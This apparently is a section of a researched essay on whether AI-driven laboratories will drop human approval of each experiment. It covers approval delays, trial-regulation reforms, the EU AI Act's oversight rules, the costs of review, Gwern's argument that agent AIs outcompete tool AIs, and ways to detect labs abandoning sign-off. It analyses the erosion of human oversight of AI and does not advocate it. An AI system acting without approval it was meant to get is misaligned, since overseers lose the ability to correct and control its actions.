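Suppose a laboratory tests a drug on mice in six rounds of six weeks each. Its software redesigns the study after each round, and the committee takes two weeks to approve each amendment. With five amendments between rounds, the project takes 46 weeks. The table compares this with a protocol that needs fewer amendments, and with a faster study that gets its answer from blood tests in two weeks.

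| Amendments | Six-week rounds | Two-week rounds |
|---|---|---|
| After every round | 46 weeks | 22 weeks |
| One, halfway through | 38 weeks | 14 weeks |
| None | 36 weeks | 12 weeks |

Amendments lengthen the slower project by 28% and the faster one by 83%, although the committee takes the same time in both. Faster proposals help much less. If software instantly designs each new round, which used to take a scientist a week, the slower project shrinks from 51 weeks to 46.

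Redesigning can still be worth the wait. A fixed plan that needed eight rounds to reach the same answer would take 48 weeks, two more than the redesigned study, and would use more mice. If it needed only seven rounds, it would take 42 weeks and finish sooner than the redesigned study, but it would not use fewer mice.

The laboratory can also avoid most of the wait by requesting approval at the start for the whole dose range and the largest number of mice it might need. It can then file an amendment based on early results in the fourth week, so that approval arrives as the round ends. But a committee cannot assess the harm of "any compound at any dose", so a protocol broad enough to cover everything an algorithm might propose is unlikely to pass.

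### The approval's share of the pipeline

Fixed waits limit the gain from faster research, just as a fixed decision latency limits the gain from a faster robot. *Operation TrialBlazer*, a US Department of Health and Human Services plan to speed up early clinical research, reports an average of 380 days between a company's request for a preliminary FDA meeting and its application to begin a first human trial. The 30-day review comes after that.

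| Preparation | Days preparing | Days in review | Total | Review's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current average | 380 | 30 | 410 | 7% |
| Ten times as fast | 38 | 30 | 68 | 44% |
| Instant | 0 | 30 | 30 | 100% |

Even if preparation took no time, the process could run at most 13.7 times as fast. Halving the review would save only 4% of the total time today, but 22% if preparation were ten times as fast. A tenfold speedup is a long way off, because companies usually spend part of those 380 days on animal safety studies that last weeks by design. For now, shortening the preparation would do more than shortening the review to get drugs to people sooner.

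### Reforms in 2025 and 2026

The FDA's new pilot for faster INDs also focuses less on the 30-day review than on the work before it (Wicks, 2026, *FDA's Expedited IND Pilot Comes Into Focus*). The FDA will accept parts of an application as companies finish them and encourages ethics review to run at the same time. Companies had until October 30, 2026 to apply to the pilot. Outside institutions will advise on the completed parts, but the law firm Ropes & Gray notes in *HHS Operation TrialBlazer* (2026) that the 30-day clock will still start only when every part is in.

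The overhaul of US biosafety rules will make some experiments easier to start and others harder. The current guidelines are nearly 50 years old and cover recombinant and synthetic genetic material. NIH (2025) announced that it would modernize them. It released a draft on August 19, 2026 and took comments until October 19, according to its *Biosafety and Biosecurity Policy*. A timetable in NIH's *Biosafety Modernization Initiative* (2026) scheduled the final policy for autumn 2026.

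NIH's *Request for Comment* describes a draft policy that would extend the rules to all biohazards and remove paperwork for low-risk research. The draft would also strengthen the role of biosafety committees. NIH's *Draft Policy Table of Changes* (2026) lists what would count as a biohazard, including natural disease-causing microbes, toxins, and genetically modified organisms other than plants. A robotic laboratory that edits harmless bacteria might therefore start sooner. A laboratory growing an unmodified pathogen, which the recombinant-DNA rules do not cover, would come under the policy for the first time.

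Britain changed its clinical-trial rules on April 28, 2026. The law firm Hogan Lovells writes in HLC's *UK clinical trials* that a single application now goes to the regulator and an ethics committee, with a decision due within 30 days, or 14 for early trials in healthy volunteers. Sponsors of the lowest-risk trials, about a fifth of the total, need only notify the regulator. The Health Research Authority's *Transforming the UK's clinical trial landscape* says the notification scheme also covers some amendments. For a trial that keeps changing, this could matter more than a quicker first approval.

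The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Legislation to speed up clinical trials comes into force* (2026) reports government figures for the combined review. Approval takes 41 days on average, and the time to set up a trial has fallen from 169 days to 122. If the 122 days include the 41, about two thirds of the set-up time is spent on steps other than approval.

The EU's plans are less advanced. The European Commission's *European Biotech Act* (2025), proposed in December 2025, would cut the time limit for approving a clinical trial from 75 days to 47 when regulators need no further information, and from 106 to 76 when they do, according to Morgan Lewis' *The European Commission Proposes Biotech Act to Support Development of Biotech Products* (2026). RAPS's *EFPIA pushes for shorter trial approval times in EU Biotech Act* reports that EFPIA, the drug industry's European federation, wants deeper cuts.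 An agenda from the Council of the EU (2026) shows that member states were still going through the trial amendments article by article in July 2026. Since January, 23 of them have been piloting a faster procedure, according to Jones Day's *The Proposed European Biotech Act* (2026).

China has halved the time limit for its drug regulator, the NMPA, to review tr"ial applications for some new drugs. Since 2019, a company has been able to start a trial if the NMPA raises no objection within 60 working days. Covington's *China Proposes to Expand 30-Day Review Pathway for Innovative Drug Trials* (2025) describes a draft that cut this to 30 working days for certain innovative drugs, after a pilot that began in 2024. The NMPA has since adopted the shorter limit. It says reviews already took only about 50 working days on average (NMPA, 2025).

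Thirty working days is six weeks, so even the faster Chinese route allows the regulator more time than the FDA has. China's advantage in early trials must therefore have another source, and HHS points to trials that doctors start themselves, which China uses for cell and gene therapies among others. A researcher in China with an idea and funding can test a treatment in people this way, while a comparable US trial might wait years to start. HHS acknowledges that this somewhat weakens oversight and quality control.

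### The EU AI Act and research

The EU's AI Act has an article on human oversight, but that article doesn't require human approval of experiments that AI proposes.

Article 2(6) of the Act, as quoted by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, exempts AI systems "specifically developed and put into service for the sole purpose" of research. The Act therefore does not apply to a Bayesian optimization program that a university wrote to run its own furnaces.

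General-purpose models are less clearly exempt. GPT-5, which designed the protein mixtures at Ginkgo, was made for many purposes besides science. A recital explaining the law's aims, published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, says that AI systems used in research but not developed solely for it remain subject to the Act. The AI safety organization Apollo Research also reads the exemption as narrow. EFPIA reads it more broadly, arguing that AI "used solely for the purpose of medicines R&D" is exempt, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. The exemption depends on why a system was developed as well as how it is used, so EFPIA's reading fits a purpose-built drug-design model better than a chatbot that chemists have adopted. Companies and researchers have asked the Commission to clarify the exemption, particularly for pre-clinical work, and Interoperable Europe says guidance on the Act's high-risk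 rules is due during 2026.

A system that falls outside the exemption still doesn't need a person to approve its experiments. The oversight rules cover only high-risk systems, mainly those used in areas such as hiring, policing and credit, or as safety parts of regulated products. Choosing the next reaction is not a listed use. The European Commission's *Article 14* text requires makers of high-risk systems to let people understand the output, override it and stop the system safely. It requires human confirmation before anyone acts on a result only for remote biometric identification, where two people must normally confirm it. Supervision by exception could meet the other requirements. An amendment in July 2026 postponed these duties to December 2027 at the earliest, The National Law Review reported that month.

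### Protection and delay

The legal checks exist because researchers have abused people who could not protect themselves. In the Tuskegee study, US health officials left hundreds of Black men with syphilis untreated for decades to watch the disease progress. The doctors approved each other's work, so more careful approval within the team would not have helped. Some members of an ethics committee have nothing to gain from the experiment, unlike a chemist reviewing her own laboratory's proposals. Keeping an algorithm within a budget and a search space does not protect the patients and animals who bear the risk, unless somebody has written their interests into its limits.

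Some evidence suggests that committees change what researchers do. *Critical Analysis of Assessment Studies of the Animal Ethics Review Process* describes a study of Swedish animal ethics committees between 1989 and 2000. The committees approved most applications, but 18.1% only after changes, and most of the changes were meant to reduce the animals' suffering. Some critics see the high approval rate as a sign that the committees don't work, while others reply that nobody has said what share ought to fail. The rate also leaves out any bad studies that researchers never proposed because they expected a refusal.

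Joshua Pearce, an engineering professor at Western University in Canada, makes the opposite case in *Ethics as if Your Life Depended on It* (2026). He accepts that research needs ethical limits but argues that slow committees cause more deaths than they prevent, because patients with fatal diseases die while trials wait to start. He wants these patients to have more say over the risks they take, with independent boards monitoring safety.

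Pearce replies to two critics in *Responses to Commentaries on “Ethics as if Your Life Depended on It”* (Pearce, 2026). By Pearce's account, Min-Fu Tsan says that there are no data showing that ethics review delays trials, and that the US requirement for a single board in multi-site studies has ended duplicate reviews. Pearce cites a study in which the median time from the first call to a central board's approval was 216 days, and adds that the requirement doesn't cover most industry trials. Robert Steel shares Pearce's frustration with delay but worries that easier access to experimental drugs outside trials would slow the collection of reliable data. Pearce says he wants patients to get the drugs within trials.

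Pearce has good evidence for the delay. The 216 days may include time that research teams spent preparing documents, but he also cites a "Real-Time IRB" project that cut a board's turnaround from 63 days to 18.8. The mortality claim is much harder to establish, because it requires an estimate of how many deaths the committees prevented, which nobody can observe.

The Real-Time IRB result also supports a more modest reform than his, in which committees keep their authority but work much faster. The board cut about six weeks from its turnaround without patients or researchers taking over its job. If an animal committee could match that cut, the 46-week mouse project would take about 39 weeks, and the committee would still review every amendment.

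## Economic pressure to drop the approval step

If a scientist's time costs $90 an hour and she spends two minutes reviewing a proposal, approving it costs $3. That is 0.15% of the price of a $2,000 custom synthesis but three times the price of a $1 well on a test plate.

The formula that compared waiting time with running time also works in dollars. Let C be the cost of running an experiment and A the cost of approving it, and suppose that a reviewer raises the share of useful experiments from p to q. She lowers the cost of each useful result when

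q/p > 1 + A/C

The table assumes that 20% of experiments would be useful without her.

| Cost of one experiment | Approval cost relative to it | Useful share she has to reach |
|---|---|---|
| $2,000 | 0.15% | 20.03% |
| $100 | 3% | 20.6% |
| $10 | 30% | 26% |
| $1 | 300% | 80% |

A good chemist might well manage 26%, but hardly anyone could reach 80% in a difficult search. So a reviewer can start to cost more than she saves because experiments have become cheaper, even if she is as good at her job as before.

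Some laboratories already run too many experiments for people to approve each one. Recursion, a drug company in Salt Lake City, has robots that can run up to 2.2 million cell experiments a week, according to Scientific American. At two minutes each, approving them would take about 1,800 full-time reviewers and cost $6.6 million a week. The Next Web (2026) reports that Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center used an Amazon service to design nearly 300,000 antibodies and sent the top 100,000 for testing. One person spending two minutes on each of those would have needed 83 working weeks, whereas choosing a cut-off on a ranked list takes one decision.

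A laboratory under cost pressure can also keep the approval step but shorten it. A ten-second glance costs 25 cents, which removes nearly all of the expense but also most of the benefit, even though the records still show that a person approved every well.

### What an idle hour costs

Idle equipment often costs more than the reviewer's salary. A $5 million laboratory written off over five years costs about $114 an hour, day and night. When a nine-to-five reviewer approved each run, the robot with one-hour runs completed 45 a week instead of 168 and stood idle for the other 123 hours, which wasted about $14,000 a week. This raised the equipment cost per run from $114 to $426, and the $312 difference is about a hundred times the cost of the reviewer's two minutes.

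Idle time costs more at larger installations. In December 2025 the US energy secretary opened a $47 million robotic system, built by Ginkgo, at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory. Spread over the same five years, that price comes to about $1,070 an hour, so 123 idle hours a week would waste $132,000.

These figures overstate the loss for a laboratory that has nothing worthwhile to run at night. The owner has already paid for the equipment, so the only loss from an idle hour is what the laboratory would have learned in it, minus the price of the materials. Weekend runs also add nothing if the staff already get as many results as they can check, as in the first section's example.

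Even where each idle hour does cost $114, a laboratory can reduce idle time without dropping approval. Paying reviewers $90 an hour to cover the 123 hours would cost about $11,100 a week, which is less than the $14,000 it would save unless a night-shift premium added more than 27%. A reviewer would be busy for only two minutes in every hour, so one person could serve up to 30 such laboratories, at about $370 a week for each. A company with chemists on three continents might not need a night shift. The cheapest fix, described in the section on batches, is for a chemist to approve a list on Friday afternoon and let the algorithm choose from it until Monday. Idle equipment is therefore a much stronger argument against approving one run at a time in office hours than against requiring approval at all.

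### Systems that advise and systems that act

Competition might still push laboratories to drop human approval even if each would prefer to keep it. The independent writer Gwern Branwen argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) that tool AIs, which only advise, will lose out to agent AIs, which act. With a tool AI, people approve and carry out every action, which is roughly the arrangement that Bengio and colleagues later proposed for science.

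His economic argument rests on Amdahl's law, the rule from computing that gives the earlier limit of 1 + L/E. If a person overseeing a trading program accounts for half the time it takes to make a trade, the program can never run more than twice as fast while she is there. The better the rest of the process gets, the more a firm gains by replacing her, even with something cheaper or faster that has worse judgement.

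Gwern's example of "advanced chess", in which people play with computer help, suggests what role people are left with. Grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the computer to catch blunders. Later, players picked among moves that several programs suggested. By about 2007, games were increasingly decided by human mistakes, some as trivial as clicking the wrong square, and people now contribute mainly by preparing openings before the game. A scientist who sets the search space and then leaves the algorithm alone has moved in the same direction. Chess has fixed rules and a clear winner, though, and it doesn't depend on lab equipment that can fail, such as a spectrometer lamp.

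His other argument is that a system learns more when it can choose its own data. Suppose a compound decomposes at some temperature between 0 and 100 °C, and a chemist wants to locate that temperature to within one degree. If she plans evenly spaced experiments in advance, she needs 99. If each experiment tests the midpoint of the remaining range, she needs only seven. An AI system that can't request the next experiment is limited to the data people give it. Geoff von Maltzahn runs a start-up, Lila Sciences, built on the same idea. According to AWS's summary of his view, AI models cannot understand science until they can design, run and learn from real experiments.

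This supports letting the system propose each experiment, but gives little reason to remove the person who approves it. In the decomposition example, she could approve all seven experiments for $21. The search would still need only seven experiments, though it would take seven decision latencies longer.

Gwern also offers a proof that an agent is never worse than a tool, because it can always choose just to give advice. He notes that the proof assumes the agent has enough data to learn when acting doesn't help and enough time to benefit from exploring. A search with 50 runs of a $2,000 synthesis may meet neither condition.

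Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) argues the opposite, that AI systems confined to narrow domains will win economically despite the advantages of agency. Much of laboratory optimization fits his description. A chemist who wants the best reaction temperature can use a surrogate model built only for that task, and would gain little from a general agent. Language models are a less clear case, since they learned most of their chemistry by predicting existing text, without choosing any experiments, and companies then gave them tools to act with. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from If Anyone Builds It, argues that companies make AI systems more agentic because their customers want it and it makes business sense.

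The strongest reply to Gwern comes from his own example. Trading firms stopped involving people in individual trades, but they still limited what their programs could do. A rule the US Securities and Exchange Commission adopted in 2010 required brokerages such as Knight Capital to check orders against set limits before they reached the market, and required the chief executive to certify the controls every year. In 2012 faulty software at Knight lost about $440 million in 45 minutes, and the commission fined the firm for breaking the rule. Even in the industry where speed is most profitable, people approve the limits and a named person certifies the controls, which is close to supervision by exception.

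Gwern thinks regulation, fear of rare disasters and unusual circumstances may slow or stop the adoption of agents. He claims only that the pressure to adopt them will always exist, which is a weaker claim than his title suggests and easier to defend.

### The slowest step

*Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, by Aghion, Jones and Jones, similarly concludes that as automation spreads, growth may depend on "what is essential and yet hard to improve". The paper builds on the economist William Baumol's observation that industries with slow productivity growth take up a growing share of the economy as others become more efficient. Farming, for example, has become vastly more productive and has shrunk towards zero as a share of output. In one of the paper's scenarios, machines take over nearly every task, and people still earn about two thirds of all income because the few tasks left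 to them are necessary and expensive. The same limit applies when machines help to produce new ideas.

A laboratory's budget can follow the same pattern. Suppose a campaign runs 800 experiments at $100 each, a scientist's approval costs $3 per experiment, and staff check 24 promising results at $400 each. Automation then cuts the cost of an experiment to $10.

| Step | Cost before | Share | Cost after | Share |
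|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running experiments | $80,000 | 87% | $8,000 | 40% |
| Approving them | $2,400 | 3% | $2,400 | 12% |
| Checking promising results | $9,600 | 10% | $9,600 | 48% |
| **Total** | **$92,000** | | **$20,000** | |

Approval costs the same as before, but its share of the budget has quadrupled, so a manager looking for savings will notice it. She will also notice that checking results now costs four times as much as approval. If dropping approval sends six more false leads to the staff who check results, checking them will cost an extra $2,400, which cancels the whole saving.

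Drug development shows the effect on a larger scale. In 2016 a team led by Joseph DiMasi at Tufts University estimated that companies spend about $1.4 billion for each drug that regulators approve, including the cost of failures, with about $965 million of it going to human trials. If everything before the trials became free, the total would fall by less than a third. A small improvement in choosing drugs for trials would be worth far more than any saving from dropping human approval of experiments. Raising the success rate in trials from 10% to 11%, for example, would cut trial spending per approved drug by about $88 million. A company with those costs has good reason to pay experts to argue over its candidates, provided the experts choose better than its models do.

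How much the slowest step limits overall speed depends on how easily something else can replace it. Aghion and colleagues assume that cheap tasks are poor substitutes for expensive ones. *Aggregate Productivity Gains from Artificial Intelligence* (Filippucci, Gal and Schief, 2026) projects AI's effect on 65 US industries and finds that Baumol's effect stays small if buyers switch easily between industries' products, or if workers and capital can move freely. In research, software can replace a reviewer who only checks that reagents are in stock, but nothing yet replaces a trial in patients.

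Charles Jones, who co-wrote the growth paper, has since applied its argument to scientific choices. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, calls the steps that hold back growth "weak links", including the decision about "what hypothesis to test". Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) draws on the essay to argue that AI will add only modestly to economic growth over that period. If choosing hypotheses is a weak link, there is a reason to automate it, though Jones expects large gains only once machines have taken over the vast majority of weak links. A laboratory that automates only the choice of experiments will still be limited by its next slow step.

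Scientists disagree about which step most limits the speed of discovery. Zitnik (2026), in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*, notes that a computer can check a candidate solution in mathematics almost instantly and at almost no cost, while a biomedical test is slow and expensive and gives only part of the answer. Zitnik describes a future in which AI continuously compares hypotheses with new results while scientists still choose which experiments to pursue. In materials science, *The AlphaFold moment for materials is not any time soon* argues that the shortage is of experimental data. It questions whether the best-funded start-ups agree, because they advertise too few jobs for experimentalists relative to machine-learning engineers.

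### Where the money is going

Investors have put billions of dollars into laboratories that need to stay busy. Lila Sciences had raised $550 million by October 2025, at a valuation of more than $1.3 billion, according to Reuters' *Exclusive-AI lab Lila Sciences tops $1.3 billion valuation with new Nvidia backing* (2025). Sacra's *Lila Sciences* reported that by June 2026 the company was in talks to raise about $2 billion more, at a valuation of roughly $8.5 billion before the new money. On December 1, 2026, Amazon committed up to $100 million to a programme that gives its researchers access to Lila's robots to test coolants, fuels and packaging, among other things, according to an announcement carried by Newsroom America.

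Lila charges customers for running experiments as well as for predictions. Sacra's *Lila's Closed-Loop Science Factories* notes that its profit margins can rise as its laboratories run closer to capacity, which gives Lila a financial reason to avoid the $114 idle hour. Lila plans to leave clinical trials, the slowest and most heavily regulated step, to partners, who will therefore bear most of the cost of a poorly chosen drug. A partner can correct for this by paying for confirmed results instead of completed runs.

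Periodic Labs, a San Francisco start-up looking for superconductors, raised $300 million in its first round from backers including Nvidia and Jeff Bezos, according to SiliconANGLE's *Periodic Labs raises $300M to accelerate scientific research with AI* (2025). Its valuation rose from $1.3 billion to about $7.5 billion in less than eight months, according to gentic.news' *Periodic Labs hits $7.5B valuation*. Its launch statement, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *AI Scientists in the Lab* (2025), promised that laboratories would give AI scientists "the tools to act". *Investing in Periodic Labs*, by its investor Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), likewise describes autonomous laboratories for AI scientists "to control". Contrary Research's *Periodic Labs* makes the strongest claim, that the technology removes the bottleneck of human involvement from some kinds of research. These statements describe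 what the company and investors hope for, and give little information about who approves a synthesis today.

In October 2026 Kevin Weil, formerly head of science at OpenAI, launched Warp Sciences with $215 million to build an automated American laboratory for drug chemistry, work that US companies now send to China (Stanciuc (2026), in *Ex-OpenAI science head Kevin Weil launches Warp Sciences with $215M*). A company that competes with cheaper foreign chemists on price has to control all its overhead, including the reviewer's $3.

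Large drug companies describe their plans more cautiously. Eli Lilly and Nvidia announced in January 2026 that they would invest up to $1 billion over five years in a joint laboratory. NVIDIA (2026) promises experiments around the clock "to support biologists and chemists" and calls the arrangement a "scientist-in-the-loop framework". At the press briefing, an Nvidia vice president called it "closed-loop discovery", according to Fierce Biotech's *Lilly, Nvidia tag on partnership with new AI co-innovation lab, $1B investment* (2026). The two descriptions are compatible if scientists approve campaigns, but not if they approve each experiment.

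Governments also want to keep up with one another. The US Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched by executive order in November 2025, aims to connect AI models, automated facilities and data from the national laboratories. The order told the Department of Energy to review its capacity for robotic laboratories that AI can direct. Scientific American reports that the mission is backed by hundreds of millions of dollars in awards, and quotes Michael Witherell, director of Berkeley Lab, as saying that the country needs "to go faster than China". In August 2025, China's State Council put science first among the six areas of its "AI Plus" plan and called for AI upgrades to research platforms and major facilities.

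Britain published an AI for Science strategy in November 2025, backed by up to £137 million. Its research agency ARIA has funded 12 small projects, at about £500,000 each, to build AI scientists that run the whole cycle from hypothesis to experiment and back. Neither programme requires laboratories to drop the approval step, but a minister who has promised faster discovery will find it hard to defend robots that stand idle at weekends because nobody is there to approve the next experiment.

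### What people still approve

The table sets these ambitions beside the practice in six laboratories, most of which earlier sections described.

| Laboratory | What people decide or approve | What the system does without approval of each step |
|---|---|---|
| A-Lab, Berkeley | The direction of research and what to test next | Runs experiments overnight and proposes the next round |
| Eve, Chalmers | Whether each plan is safe | Chooses hypotheses and designs the tests |
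| Liu and colleagues' system, Toronto | The goal, the budget and the list of samples | Chooses which sample to measure |
| Polybot, Argonne | The search space and changes of strategy | Chooses and makes each film |
| Ginkgo with GPT-5, Boston | The problem, new reagents and robot protocols | Designs thousands of mixtures |
| SAMPLE, Wisconsin | The enzyme family and the set of possible designs | Chooses, makes and tests each enzyme |

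In four of the six systems, nobody approves individual experiments, but people still set the question in all six. Researchers designed most of these systems to show what automation could do, so we can't tell from the table whether cost led them to drop individual approval. Most of the experiments were also cheap or harmless, and based on the arithmetic, individual approval should disappear first for experiments like these.

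A-Lab has had the robots and the motive to drop the approval step for three years, yet people there still decide what to test next, Scientific American reported. They probably choose which materials to pursue, since software was already choosing the recipes for each target in 2023. Gerbrand Ceder told the magazine that people who get rapid answers "stay engaged with things" and ask different questions. If so, a faster laboratory can make its scientists more useful for choosing what to study, even as it makes them less useful for approving single runs.

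Ginkgo's cloud laboratory has kept a different kind of approval, in which a scientist submits an experiment, receives a cost estimate, and decides whether to go ahead. Whoever pays has a reason to review the order. A company that gave an AI agent its own budget would remove that check, even if it never decided to drop an approval step.

### Reasons to keep a signature

Accidents cost money too. Suppose a serious accident costs a laboratory $2 million and each run has a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing one. The expected cost is $20 a run, so a reviewer who costs $3 a run and prevents half of the accidents saves $10. If she catches only 13.6% of dangerous proposals, the rate at which Anthropic's testers refused dangerous commands, she saves $2.72, which is less than she costs. If the chance of an accident is one in a million, even a perfect reviewer saves only $2. The financial case for review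 is therefore strong for reactions under pressure and weak for microlitre drops of harmless protein.

Sample cost leads to the same division. A $3 review of a $2,000 compound pays for itself if about one in 667 such reviews prevents a wasted synthesis. For a $1 well, each review would have to prevent three wasted wells to break even.

Results that fail to hold up can do harm that exceeds the cost of the experiments behind them. A-Lab's correction came more than two years after its paper, and the episode still affects the laboratory's reputation. Customers also have to worry about unreliable results. Lila says it developed a cancer treatment that engineers a patient's immune cells inside the body for about 1% of what the leading effort spent, but Scientific American notes that this remains a company case study. A buyer who can't check such a claim may want a scientist to vouch for it. Her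 endorsement is most valuable on the finished result, so this pressure favours approving results over approving experiments.

The law also requires named people, such as the study director and the qualified person described in the previous section. Patent law matters earlier, while a laboratory is still searching. In *Thaler v. Vidal* (2022), a US appeals court held that only a human can be an inventor, so a company that wants a US patent needs a person who conceived the invention. Clicking "approve" on a machine's idea may not count as conceiving it. The rule therefore gives companies a reason to keep scientists contributing ideas, but little reason to keep a reviewer who only says yes or no.

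AI-written records raise a related problem, because a person who signs a notebook she didn't write takes responsibility for decisions she may not have made. Reshma Shetty, a co-founder of Ginkgo, told NPR that the "really wild moment" was first seeing a laboratory notebook entry that the model had written (Riddle (2026), in *Scientists in 'autonomous laboratories' are starting to outsource work to robots*).

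Some people in the industry doubt that running more experiments is the best strategy. Brad Ringeisen, who directs the Innovative Genomics Institute in California, says that biologists can respond to a 90% failure rate by running many more experiments or by building better models of disease, and his institute has chosen to build better models. Lila's leaders differ in emphasis. Von Maltzahn says in IBM's *The scientific sprint* that the winners will run the best experiments "at the largest scale and fastest speed", while his chief technology officer, Andrew Beam, told Scientific American that most Nobel-level discoveries are limited by intelligence rather than throughput. If Beam is right, saving an hour of machine time matters much less than having a better idea, whether the idea comes from a person or an AI model.

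### Signs that laboratories are dropping the step

A laboratory that drops the approval step is unlikely to announce it. Coding agents are the clearest precedent, since 62% of Claude Code users had switched off some or all permission requests before Anthropic made automatic checking the default. In a laboratory, the equivalent would be a manufacturer shipping an instrument with approval turned off, or a manager raising the number of experiments one signature covers from eight to eight hundred.

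The best evidence of whether a laboratory has dropped the approval step would be logs of how many experiments each approval covers, how long the reviewer spent and how often she changed something. If the number per approval rises while she still rejects or edits a steady share, the laboratory is still reviewing experiments, but in larger groups. If her time per proposal falls to a few seconds and she stops changing anything, it has dropped the step, even if she still signs off on each proposal. Staff rosters would help where there are no logs. If a robot picks and runs single one-hour experiments all weekend, with no reviewer on duty and no list approved in advance, it is running them without approval.

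To test whether cost is the reason laboratories drop approval, researchers could compare laboratories whose experiments differ in price. If it is, approval of single experiments should disappear first for $1 wells and last for $2,000 syntheses. If laboratories with expensive, slow experiments drop it just as early, the cause must be something other than the $3 cost of review, such as greater trust in the models or a wish to look as autonomous as their rivals. Insurance contracts would also provide evidence, because the discount an insurer gives when a person signs off reflects how much it thinks that person's judgement is worth.
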